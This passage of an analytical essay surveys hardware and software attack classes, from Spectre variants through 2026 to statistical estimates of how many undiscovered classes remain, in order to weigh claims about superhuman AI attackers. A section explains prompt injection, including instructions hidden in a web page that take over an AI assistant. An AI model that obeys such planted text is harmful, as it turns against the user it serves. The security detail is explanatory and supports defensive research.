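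KAISER does not protect against Spectre. For the bounds-check version, Intel advised programmers to insert an instruction called LFENCE. *You Shall Not Bypass* (2018) describes how LFENCE forces the processor to finish the check before continuing. Because each LFENCE loses the speed gained by guessing at that point, programmers must either work out which checks are dangerous, and risk missing some, or slow down all of them. Kocher and colleagues thought real solutions would need new processor designs, along with instruction sets that specify what a processor may leak.

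### Variants of Spectre and Meltdown up to 2026

Researchers began finding variants within months. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) showed that a processor could speculatively write, as well as read, outside a list, and classed this as a minor variant. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues used the store buffer, a part of the processor that no earlier attack of this type had explored, to recover data the kernel had recently written.

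Chip makers responded to the second version of Spectre by preventing predictions trained in one program from affecting more privileged code. *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, showed that this separation can fail because the predictor updates its records asynchronously, so an update can arrive after the privilege level has changed. In 2025, *Training Solo*, by the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, showed that even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can get privileged code to mistrain its own predictions. The attack read kernel memory at 17 kilobytes per second.

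Another 2025 attack, VMScape, targeted cloud computing, where customers' virtual machines share hardware. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reports that a malicious virtual machine could read the host software's memory, including disk encryption keys, at 32 bytes per second. The researchers found that clearing the branch predictor at selected moments would prevent this with minimal slowdown in common situations.

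Two more attacks became public in August 2026. In one, an ordinary Linux program times a hardware interrupt to fall in the short gap after the processor cleans its branch predictor and before the kernel uses it, which corrupts the predictor again (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026), the attack read kernel memory with 91.97% accuracy on machines that had all the modern defences against this version of Spectre switched on. People had widely assumed that interrupts were harmless.

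The other attack targeted Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs for many customers on shared machines. *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers stole a login token from one such program by running another beside it. Cloudflare has since strengthened the isolation between programs. The company said it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the weakness in the previous three years.

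In September 2026 VUSec, the Amsterdam group, published another attack, *Branch Target Reuse*. It exploits just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running and delete it when it's no longer needed. When new code replaces the old, the processor runs the new instructions, but it may keep its old predictions about where to jump, and these can still point to places where the old code began.

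The main demonstration uses small filter programs that Linux lets ordinary users install in the kernel. The attacker installs and runs one filter, so that the predictor records its starting address, then replaces it with a second one that covers the same memory. At the next jump, the processor speculatively goes to the old starting address, which is now in the middle of the second filter. The bytes there are supposed to be harmless constants, but read from that position they form instructions that leak data. Shacham had found the same kind of hidden instructions in libc, but here the attacker can choose them.

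The attack can read any memory on modern Intel processors, at 8 bytes per second. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the hash of the administrator's password from a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04, a popular version of Linux, in three to five minutes. In that time it reads only about 1.4 to 2.4 kilobytes, which is enough because the attacker follows the kernel's records from one process to the next until they reach the right one. A strong password would stay secret even if its hash leaked, but the same method could expose other secrets that the attacker would not have to guess.

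| Attack | Year | Rate | Time to read one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 2018 | up to 503 KB/s | 33 minutes |
| Spectre (bounds check) | 2018 | about 10 KB/s | 28 hours |
| Training Solo | 2025 | 17 KB/s | 16 hours |
| VMScape | 2025 | 32 B/s | 1 year |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | 8 B/s | 4 years |

The rates don't show a clean trend, because they come from different machines and the later attacks had to get past defences that didn't exist in 2018. But even a slow leak can be serious if the attacker knows where to look.

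VUSec had less complete results elsewhere. In Firefox, the group showed that the stale predictions survive and estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but didn't build a full attack. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, other activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them. Chip makers said that processors already had the necessary tools and that software developers should use them. Linux now clears the predictions on every processor core when a new filter reuses memory from an old one, and avoids such reuse where possible. Oracle has also deployed a fix.

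Protecting the cache alone wouldn't stop every Spectre attack. In *iEnFlow*, Rong, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated one on Apple's processors in which the leak comes from the branch predictor itself and doesn't depend on traces elsewhere on the chip. Kocher and colleagues had warned in 2018 that attackers could use channels other than the cache, such as competition for the processor's arithmetic units.

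### What the specifications left out

In timing attacks, the missing detail was how long a calculation takes. RSAREF calculated the correct number on every run, and its specification didn't cover running time. In Spectre, the missing detail was work that the processor had done and then undone. The processor's final results were correct. The victim's program was also correct, and never read outside its list in any execution that the instruction set defines.

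Meltdown is less clear-cut. Lipp and colleagues say that no security problem arises at the level of the instruction set, because the program never officially receives the forbidden value. But Kocher and colleagues say that Meltdown exploits a vulnerability specific to Intel's processors. If other manufacturers could support the same kind of memory protection without this flaw, it is reasonable to call the flaw a mistake in Intel's design, even if no written rule forbade it.

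Return-oriented programming showed that defenders had overlooked how much an attacker could do by reusing existing code. The processor carried out every return correctly and W⊕X blocked injected code from running, but the victim program violated its specification by letting input overwrite its stack. Proving that the program handled memory correctly would have prevented the attack, even if nobody had heard of gadgets. But proving that RSAREF returned the right number, or that Spectre's victim never read outside its list, would not have prevented either leak.

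## How often new attack classes have appeared since the 1970s

Three well-documented surprises show that new attack classes appear, but estimating how often takes a longer list with dates. Each of the 20 classes below is dated by the first public account detailed enough for other people to check. Technology is called "old" if it had been in wide use for about five years or more by that date. A strict count includes only classes that broke a kind of assumption no earlier class on the list had broken.

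| Year | Attack class | Assumption it broke | Technology | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Memory overwriting (buffer overflow) | Users can write only to their own memory | New | Counts |
| 1972 | Race conditions | Nothing changes between a check and the step that relies on it | New | Counts |
| 1972 | Trojan horses | Software that looks legitimate is legitimate | New | Counts |
| 1985 | Screen emanations | Outsiders get only a machine's intended outputs | Old | Counts |
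| 1995 | Timing attacks | Running time reveals very little about a key | Old | Repeats emanations |
| 1996 | Fault attacks | Hardware errors don't help attackers | Old | Counts |
| 1998 | Power analysis | Power use reveals nothing about a key | Old | Repeats emanations |
| 1998 | Padding oracles | Error messages about malformed data are harmless | New | Repeats emanations |
| 1998 | SQL injection | What a visitor types is data, not a command | New | Counts |
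| 1998 | Server-side request forgery | Requests from the server itself are trustworthy | New | Counts |
| 1999 | Format strings | Text for printing contains no instructions | Old | Repeats SQL injection |
| 2000 | Cross-site scripting | A trusted site's pages contain only that site's code | New | Repeats SQL injection |
| 2005 | Request smuggling | Two programs agree on where a message ends | Old | Counts |
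| 2007 | Return-oriented programming | Attackers who can't add code can't compute much | Old | Counts |
| 2008 | Cold boot | Memory goes blank when the power goes off | Old | Counts |
| 2014 | Rowhammer | Reading one row of memory leaves its neighbours unchanged | Old | Repeats faults |
| 2018 | Speculative execution | Work that a processor discards leaves no trace | Old | Counts |
| 2021 | Dependency confusion | A package with an internal name comes from inside the company | Old | Repeats Trojan horses |
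| 2022 | Frequency-scaling leaks (Hertzbleed) | The same number of steps takes the same time | Old | Repeats emanations |
| 2022 | Prompt injection | Text that a language model processes can't give it orders | New | Repeats SQL injection |

### Dating the classes

*Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, traces the overflow to a 1972 study by James P. Anderson. One operating system had a routine that copied data without properly checking the addresses, so a user could write code over part of the system and take control. The flaw was an unchecked address rather than an over-long input, which makes it a close relative of the attack Aleph One described in 1996. The post suggests that Aleph One's more open discussion led developers to build a variety of defences into compilers and operating systems.

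Secrecy also complicates the date for screen emanations, which the public learned about in 1985. That year, van Eck showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an ordinary television with about $15 of extra electronics could display the contents of a computer screen some distance away. Van Eck measured a range of about 50 metres for some screens and estimated a maximum of about a kilometre, allowing for a directional antenna, reflections and the stronger signals that screens gave off between the television broadcast bands. Civilian users had assumed that such eavesdropping needed professional equipment, but van Eck notes that defence specialists had known of the problem for over twenty years.

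Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1996) had made fault attacks public by 31 October 1996, in *On the Importance of Checking Computations*. The attacks are often dated to 1997 because people usually cite the later version, *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997). Many RSA programs sign a message by calculating one result modulo a secret prime p and another modulo a secret prime q, then combining them. Boneh and colleagues found that if such a program makes an error, a single bad signature can reveal the key.

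A small example shows why. Suppose the secret primes are 5 and 7, so the public modulus is 35, and the public exponent is 5. The correct signature on the message 2 is 32, but a hardware error in the half of the calculation that uses 7 changes the output to 17. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the public exponent and dividing by 35, which should leave the message as the remainder. Here 17⁵ leaves 12, which differs from the message by 10. The half that uses 5 was correct, so this difference is a multiple of 5, but because of the error it is not a multiple of 7. The greatest common divisor of 10 and 35 is therefore 5, one of the secret primes.

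In June 1998, Kocher announced an attack on smartcards that needed no errors, in *Differential Power Analysis*. In Kocher's example, the attacker records a card's power use during 1,000 encryptions with DES, then a standard cipher. For each of the 64 possible values of 6 bits of the key, the attacker predicts one bit inside each encryption and uses it to sort the recordings into two groups. If the guessed value is right, the groups' average power use differs at the moments when the card handles the predicted bit; otherwise the difference is close to zero. Doing this eight times, with 6 different key bits each time, recovers 48 of the key's 56 bits, and a quick search finds the rest. Every smartcard that Kocher's company tested was vulnerable.

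That December, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) described two web attacks. The first worked on websites that pasted a visitor's input into a database command. A visitor asked for a phone number could type the number followed by a second command, and the database would run both. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it wasn't a problem. The second attack reached an administration page that accepted requests only from the server it ran on. A visitor could get around this by having another program on the same server fetch the page, an early form of what is now called server-side request forgery.

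The recorded date of an attack's first publication can only move earlier, when somebody finds an older account. Daniel Bleichenbacher published the idea of a padding oracle in 1998, in an attack on RSA, but it is often dated to 2002, when Serge Vaudenay used it against a common way of encrypting long messages. In both attacks, the attacker sends altered messages to a server and works out the secret text from which ones the server rejects as badly padded.

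Format strings have a similar history. C programs print text from a template in which special codes mark where values should go. If a program uses a stranger's text as the template, the stranger can supply codes that read or change memory. Tymm Twillman posted a working example in September 1999, but *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition* dates the public alarm to 23 June 2000, when someone released an exploit for the popular file server WU-FTPD that exposed tens of thousands of machines. The title of the mailing-list thread containing Rosenthal's *WuFTPD* (2000) dates that hole to at least 1994. Programmers had been able to see such mistakes in their own source code for years, and in September 2000 Evans's *Format strings* (2000) reported finding several more in one evening with a single text search.

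In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include hostile code in a page it sends to someone else. CERT's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000) made the attack widely known on 2 February. Two days later, Hollebeek's *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory* (2000) corrected news reports that had treated it as a single bug.

The later classes outside the processor are easier to date. Request smuggling exploits a difference in how two web servers determine where a request ends, so the leftover part of one request becomes the start of another person's. In a cold boot attack, someone restarts a computer and reads encryption keys from its memory chips, which keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package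 with the same name as a company's internal one, and the company's build tools download the attacker's package instead.

Hertzbleed disproved the repaired password check's assumption that equal numbers of steps take equal time. Modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data they process. Code that takes the same number of clock cycles for every secret can therefore still take different amounts of time.

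### Prompt injection

Prompt injection appeared with applications built on large language models. A developer might write the instruction "translate this into French" and append whatever the user submits. The model receives both as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. If the user's text contains an instruction to do something else instead, the model may follow it. Riley Goodside posted examples in September 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection.

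In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could take over an AI assistant by hiding instructions in a web page that the assistant read for its user. This matters more as models gain access to email, files and payment systems.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data is never run as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because they are designed to follow instructions written in ordinary text. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions and restrict what it may do, but neither measure removes the underlying weakness. Whether prompt injection is a new class depends on the rule used to define a class. Its mechanism is new, but SQL injection had already exploited the assumption that input is only data in 1998.

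### What the Common Weakness Enumeration counts

Attack classes could also be counted using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue, instead of a hand-made list. The CWE contained 956 weaknesses on 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The full catalogue has 1,477 entries, but most of the others are headings and alternative ways of arranging the list.

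CWE has four levels. MITRE defines a *pillar* as the most abstract kind of weakness, such as "Incorrect Calculation". A *class* is more specific but usually independent of any language or technology. A *base* weakness has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it, and a *variant* is narrower still. SQL injection is a base weakness. It falls under the class for injection, which falls under the pillar "Improper Neutralization", and it has a variant for one database library. Cross-site scripting is another base weakness in the same class, so the two count separately at the base level but as one at the class level.

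Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Views* puts the number of pillars, the broadest categories in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, at only ten. The number of kinds of weakness can therefore be ten or several hundred, depending on the level counted. The count at each level can also change without anyone discovering an attack, because MITRE moves entries between levels. In version 4.0, it turned 18 base weaknesses into classes and 24 into variants, and demoted "Observable Discrepancy", the heading above timing leaks, from class to base.

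Growth in the catalogue is just as hard to interpret. MITRE (2019) listed 808 weaknesses in September 2019, and the total has grown by 148 since then. But MITRE started to include hardware around that time, and the catalogue had 75 hardware weaknesses by 2020, equal to about half the increase. CWE also lists mistakes, not attacks, so it has no natural place for return-oriented programming, which is a way of exploiting an overflow caused by a programmer's mistake.

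### The rate per decade

All 20 classes count under the loose rule, and 11 count under the strict rule. The strict rule excludes even timing attacks, because van Eck had already shown that a machine can leak information through a signal nobody intended as an output. The rates below cover the 57 years from 1970 to 2026.

| Count | Classes | Rate per decade | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
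| All technology, loose | 20 | 3.5 | 2.1 to 5.4 |
| All technology, strict | 11 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| Old technology, loose | 12 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Old technology, strict | 6 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

A Poisson interval gives the range of rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, assuming that discoveries arrive independently at a constant average rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because discoveries aren't independent and the list is incomplete. Kocher, for example, had a part in timing attacks, power analysis and Spectre. The list also omits classes such as clickjacking, which tricks people into clicking on something they can't see. Adding five more such classes would raise the loose rate to 4.4.

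### Old technology and new technology

Only attacks on old technology directly support the claim that defenders missed a flaw they could have found. Speculative execution attacks are the clearest case, because processors had used speculative execution for more than twenty years before the attacks were discovered. Format string attacks are nearly as clear, since the vulnerable code was public and the flaw was easy to search for.

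SQL injection, by contrast, was publicly described in 1998, when databases were old but websites that passed strangers' input to them were only a few years old and few people had examined them. Prompt injection became public within a few years of the first commercial applications built on large language models. These cases are evidence that new technology brings new attacks, which is a reason to distrust new systems but not systems that have withstood decades of scrutiny.

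Several of the labels are debatable. The 1972 attacks count as new because computers shared by people who didn't trust each other were fairly recent, but calling the attacks old would also be reasonable. Rowhammer counts as old because the type of memory it affects dates from the 1970s. But Yoongu Kim and colleagues, who described the problem in 2014, found it only in modules made from 2010 onwards. By then the memory cells had become small enough to disturb one another, so earlier designers hadn't missed the problem.

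If the rates for old technology stay the same, the chance of at least one new class in the next ten years is about 88% under the loose rule and 65% under the strict one. These figures are for computing as a whole, and a new class might not affect a particular system. For example, most cold boot attacks don't affect a server in a locked room.

### Whether the rate is changing

The loose list has nine classes from 1987 to 2006 and seven from 2007 to 2026. With counts this small, the underlying rate could have done anything from falling by about three quarters to more than doubling. The strict list has only one class after 2008, speculative execution, which looks more like a slowdown. But the strict rule also makes it harder for later classes to qualify, because each class that counts rules out later ones that break the same assumption.

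No class on the list dates from 2025 or 2026. The processor attacks of those years, such as Training Solo and Branch Target Reuse, are variants of Spectre. CWE's October 2026 release added 16 weaknesses, including one for chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. That is a kind of mistake and not yet a class of attack. The gap doesn't mean much so soon, since Microsoft dismissed SQL injection when it first heard of it, and format strings took nine months to attract wide attention. (What gets into the public record at all is a separate problem.)

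Meanwhile, the amount of security research and software has grown enormously. The public list of known vulnerabilities began with 321 entries in 1999, according to Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape*. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) counts 39,080 in the year to June 2025, about 120 times as many. The comparison is rough because the 321 were a starting list, not a full year's discoveries. New classes have clearly not become more frequent at that rate, so there are now far fewer per reported vulnerability. Cyentia also found that the number of weakness types reported each month rose from 20 to more than 130 over a decade, but more reports and better labelling could explain that rise even if nobody had found a new type.

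The roughly flat rate of new classes, despite much more research, has at least two possible explanations. New classes might be running out, and then even a far more capable attacker would find few. Or plenty might remain that take more effort to find, while most researchers work on known classes because that produces results sooner. An attacker with cheap and abundant expertise could then find many quickly. Counts of past discoveries fit both explanations, so they can't show how many new classes a much smarter attacker would find.

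## What the historical record leaves out

A list of attack classes contains only attacks that somebody found and published. The unknown-channels argument uses such a list to support the prediction that a superhuman attacker will find a class that works against a particular system. Some gaps in the list make attackers look stronger than they are, and others make them look weaker.

### Gaps that make attackers look stronger

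People usually write about the systems they break, but not about the six months they spent failing to break one. *The state of null results*, a survey of researchers, found that 68% of those with null results had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. IEEE's *Sean Peisert on the Value of Failed Experiments in Cybersecurity* describes LASER, a computer security workshop that invites negative results. But the published attacks would look much the same whether attackers succeeded once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

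*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful search for a flaw along with the other attempts. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash OpenBSD machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen lesser findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

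Academic incentives also favour attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. Security conferences and journals had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI ones were closer to even, with 332 and 297. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold up against many systems and attackers. (The count covers AI security only, and companies often keep their defences private.)

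Researchers also favor popular processors and browsers, which are easy to obtain and experiment on and whose flaws affect many people. Spectre, Meltdown and Branch Target Reuse all need the attacker's own code to run on the victim's machine, which browsers and cloud servers allow by design. AI hasn't changed this preference much. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model found against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. These attacks are weak evidence about the security of a controller that has one narrow input and never runs anyone else's code. The bias matters less for leaks, since smartcards are simple devices and every one that Kocher's company tested leaked its key.

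A laboratory demonstration shows that a channel exists, but the researchers may have chosen the processor, limited other activity on the machine and known exactly what software it was running. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates to a model. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, but a defence also has to work in more realistic conditions. A list that dates each class of attack by its first demonstration includes the class regardless of how favourable the conditions were.

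Systems that nobody has broken don't appear on the list. This is hard to correct because, as Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, no observation can prove that a system is secure, whereas one successful attack proves that it isn't. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That could mean the password was good enough or that nobody had tried to guess it.

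Herley also points out that if a prediction has no deadline, no observation can prove it wrong. "A superhuman attacker will eventually find a way in" is one such prediction. To test it, somebody would have to name a system and limit the attacker's time or budget.

### A class that stayed secret for four decades

The public learned about screen emanations in 1985, but the US military had known since 1943 that its cipher machines gave off readable signals. This account comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Singel (2008) reported its declassification in *Declassified NSA Document Reveals the Secret History of TEMPEST*.

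A researcher at a Bell Telephone laboratory was testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages. Each time the machine advanced a step, an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike, and the researcher found that the spikes revealed the message. The Army's Signal Corps reportedly dismissed this as a "dubious and esoteric laboratory phenomenon" and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building across the street, about 80 feet from the Army's cipher centre in New York, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text.

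Bell then built a shielded machine, but the Army rejected it because it trapped heat and was hard to maintain. Instead, it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across, or about 50 feet in each direction, even though Bell had read the messages from 80 feet away. After the war the people involved went home, the files disappeared, and apparently everyone forgot about the problem until the CIA rediscovered it on the same model of machine in 1951.

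Government codemakers then examined their other cipher machines, and every one they tested leaked. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of rotors moving. This leak closely resembles those exploited by the power analysis that Kocher made public in 1998, some four decades later. NSA adds that its people found new leaks faster than they could suppress them, and suggests that "the attack is more exciting than the defense". The preference for attack that Zhang found in published papers therefore existed in unpublished work too.

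Other countries may also have known. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced less interference. Ten years later, Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above its communications area. The NSA had already learned that ordinary microphones could pick up enough sound from a cipher machine to reveal what it was processing.

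Anyone who relied on the public record would have dated this class 42 years too late. The record may still be incomplete, because nearly all of the parts headed "Seismics" and "Flooding" were withheld from the released history. The case also shows the risk of discounting laboratory demonstrations too heavily, as the Signal Corps did.

Victims may fail to notice an attack even when nobody is hiding the research. An eavesdropper who only listens, for example, leaves no trace. The record also omits classes of attack that nobody has discovered. If finding one would take a thousand years of expert work, people may never have come close to it.

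These gaps affect different quantities, so they don't simply cancel out. More classes exist than the list shows, because some are secret or undiscovered. Unreported failures and convenient targets also lead the literature to overstate how many systems a typical class threatens. One can therefore expect many more discoveries and still expect most of them to fail against a small, isolated system.

### The Good-Turing estimate

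Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) presents a method based on a formula that Alan Turing had suggested. If someone catches N animals at random and n₁ species appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N.

The same formula can be applied to attacks. Here is an invented record of 50 finds:

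| Kind of attack | Times found |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 21 |
| SQL injection | 13 |
| Race condition | 8 |
| Timing attack | 4 |
| Format string | 2 |
| Fault attack | 1 |
| Power analysis | 1 |

Two kinds of attack, the fault attack and the power analysis, appear only once among the 50 finds, so the chance that the next find is of a new kind is about 2/50, or 4%. This estimate is the share of finds that would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 49, and those two are the only ones that would have been.

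The formula doesn't estimate how many kinds remain unseen. The 4% could come from two kinds that each account for 2% of finds, or from 2,000 that each account for 0.002%. Good notes that the results would be practically the same if the number of species were infinite. Efron and Thisted (1976) met the same limit when they estimated Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once. From such counts they calculated that he knew at least 35,000 more, but they could not set an upper bound.

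*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the formula to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. Each "species" was a different path through an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the next input had about a 1 in 142,000 chance of finding a new one. After 24 hours, the chance was 1 in 1.3 million. But these figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could have generated from its starting files.

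The estimate can be wrong even with a single searcher, if that searcher learns as it goes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that use earlier results to guide later inputs. Reaching the intended level of safety might take orders of magnitude longer than those estimators indicate.

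A change of searcher is worse, because the formula assumes that the next find comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that automated tests had run the flawed code five million times without catching the problem. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If an attacker made a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice was numbered 65,535, and the program wrote outside its memory.

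Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that randomly alters them is very unlikely to produce such a frame. But someone who reads the code and notices the special number knows what to build. An estimate based on the fuzzer's results could have accurately predicted what the fuzzer would find next but been no help in predicting what the model would find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company found AI-discovered vulnerabilities more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. A Good-Turing estimate based on the vulnerabilities humans have found therefore can't be applied to those a machine would find.

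The FFmpeg flaw was still a memory error, a very old kind of mistake. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of them. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because Firefox has a modular design that humans can reason about. It concludes that "the defects are finite", but warns that AI-written code might outgrow human understanding.

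This is good evidence about flaws in Firefox's source code but weaker evidence about new classes of attack, because a review of that code would not reveal an unknown leak in the processor running it. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because existing tools can confirm them automatically, so their search would mostly find known kinds of flaw.

### An inexhaustible supply or a large finite one

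Bayes' rule can show how much the historical count should change someone's mind about the number of classes left. Suppose one hypothesis is that classes never run out and people find 0.4 a year on average, or 20 in 50 years. The other is that there are 100 classes in total, all equally hard to find, so discoveries slow down as fewer remain. Nobody knows the real rates, so assume each of the 100 classes has a 20% chance of being found in 50 years, which makes the second hypothesis predict 20 discoveries as well.

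The list of 20 classes runs from 1972 to 2022. The probability of exactly 20 discoveries in that period is 8.9% if the supply of classes is inexhaustible (a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20) and 9.9% if the pool is finite (a binomial distribution). The count is therefore 1.12 times as likely with a finite pool, so someone who started at 50% for each hypothesis would end up at 53% for the finite pool.

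The dates don't help much either. If people searched equally hard throughout, the finite pool predicts 10.6 discoveries in the first 25 years and 9.4 in the next 25, while an inexhaustible supply predicts 10 in each period. The actual list has six from before 1997 and 14 from later. That favours the inexhaustible supply by about 1.6 to 1 and lowers the probability of the finite pool to 41%. But far more people were searching in the later period, which could produce this pattern under either hypothesis.

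A much larger search would distinguish between the two hypotheses. The table shows how many more classes of attack each one predicts for a given amount of searching, measured in years at the historical pace.

| Further searching | Inexhaustible supply | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years | 40 | 29 |
| 500 years | 200 | 71 |

If AI systems did 500 years' worth of searching and found about 200 new classes of attack, that would rule out a pool of only 100. Finding about 70 would almost rule out a supply that yields new classes at a constant rate, but an inexhaustible supply in which each class is harder to find than the last could still explain the slowdown.

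If independent searchers keep finding the same classes of attack, including difficult ones, there are probably few others within their reach. Some evidence of this kind exists for individual flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws the model found were already under public discussion. If the two searches had been independent and every flaw equally easy to find, the total would be about three times the number under public discussion. The true total is probably higher, because searchers tend to find the same easy flaws. Nobody has a comparable figure for classes, since human researchers and AI models have both learned about the known ones and can't rediscover them independently.

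Knowing whether the supply of attack classes is inexhaustible or limited to 100 wouldn't tell us whether any of them works against a particular system. Every attack in an inexhaustible supply might need the attacker's code to run on the target, and a pool of 100 might include one that doesn't. Better evidence would come from giving capable human and machine attackers a small isolated system and a fixed budget, and publishing every failure.

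## How new attack classes are discovered

Nobody knows how many attack classes remain undiscovered, but people have left good accounts of how they found earlier ones. These accounts help us judge the claim that a smarter attacker would find more classes, and sooner. A better thinker could have found a class early if it stayed hidden for decades because nobody had the right idea, but better thinking would have helped less if finding it took slow measurements on physical chips.

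### Covert channels before timing attacks

Lampson described a forerunner of Kocher's 1996 timing attack in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who wants to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file or encode it in the bill for its services. It might also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that an accomplice on the same computer can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody built to carry information, *covert channels*. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code it gets through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

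In 1993, the US government's National Computer Security Center published a manual for finding such channels, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. Removing them was harder. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing them seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount.

Lampson's program is written to leak data, whereas the programs Kocher attacked leaked their keys only because their running time depended on the key. To get from Lampson's case to Kocher's, a reader had to ask whether a program not written to leak could still do so. Lampson described an example in 1983, the Tenex password check, although it didn't involve timing. So a careful reader could have predicted that running time would reveal something about a key, and cryptographers did expect that much.

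Recovering the whole key required Kocher's idea of predicting how long each step would take. The measurements came from an ordinary PC. The physics and equipment would have allowed someone to do this years earlier.

Lampson also wrote that the number of possible leaks in an operating system is surprisingly large "but certainly not infinite", and that there is probably no rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. This passage could support either side of the dispute over superhuman attackers.

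### Borrowed code before return-oriented programming

In June 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer was defending a Linux patch that stopped programs from running code on the stack. *Non-executable stack patch* (Solar Designer, 1997) also explained how to bypass the patch by overwriting the return address with the address of a library function, though Solar Designer had not yet tried this. Two months later, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* gave a working example and a partial fix.

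The June message contains another hint of Shacham's attack, which came ten years later. Solar Designer had taken care to stop attackers from jumping to one particular return instruction, because it is a single byte long and almost any program is likely to contain it. Shacham's attack also relied on useful instructions that turn up by chance.

Krahmer (2005) came much closer in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*. On the new 64-bit processors, programs passed values to functions in registers instead of on the stack, so the old trick of jumping straight into a library function no longer worked. Krahmer revived it by chaining together fragments of existing code that each ended in a return. The chain loaded the right registers and then called the library function. Krahmer wrote a tool to find suitable fragments, and noticed that a fragment could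 start partway through an instruction. Krahmer explained that the technique works because complex programs already contain much of the code an attacker wants. A remote-login server, for instance, must contain code that opens a command shell.

Defenders knew about this line of work. Roemer and colleagues cite publications from 1997, 1999 and 2005 as evidence that people understood W⊕X was not foolproof, but Intel and AMD still thought it was strong enough to build support for it into their processors.

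By 2005, the chaining, the hidden instructions and the automated search had all been published. Shacham points out that Krahmer's attack still depended on particular library functions and could only run straight through, without making decisions. Nobody had shown that fragments alone could carry out arbitrary computation. Showing this took skill and patience, but no equipment beyond a PC and a copy of a publicly available code library. A careful reader of the earlier work had a better chance of predicting this case than any other here.

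### Fogh's failed experiment before Meltdown

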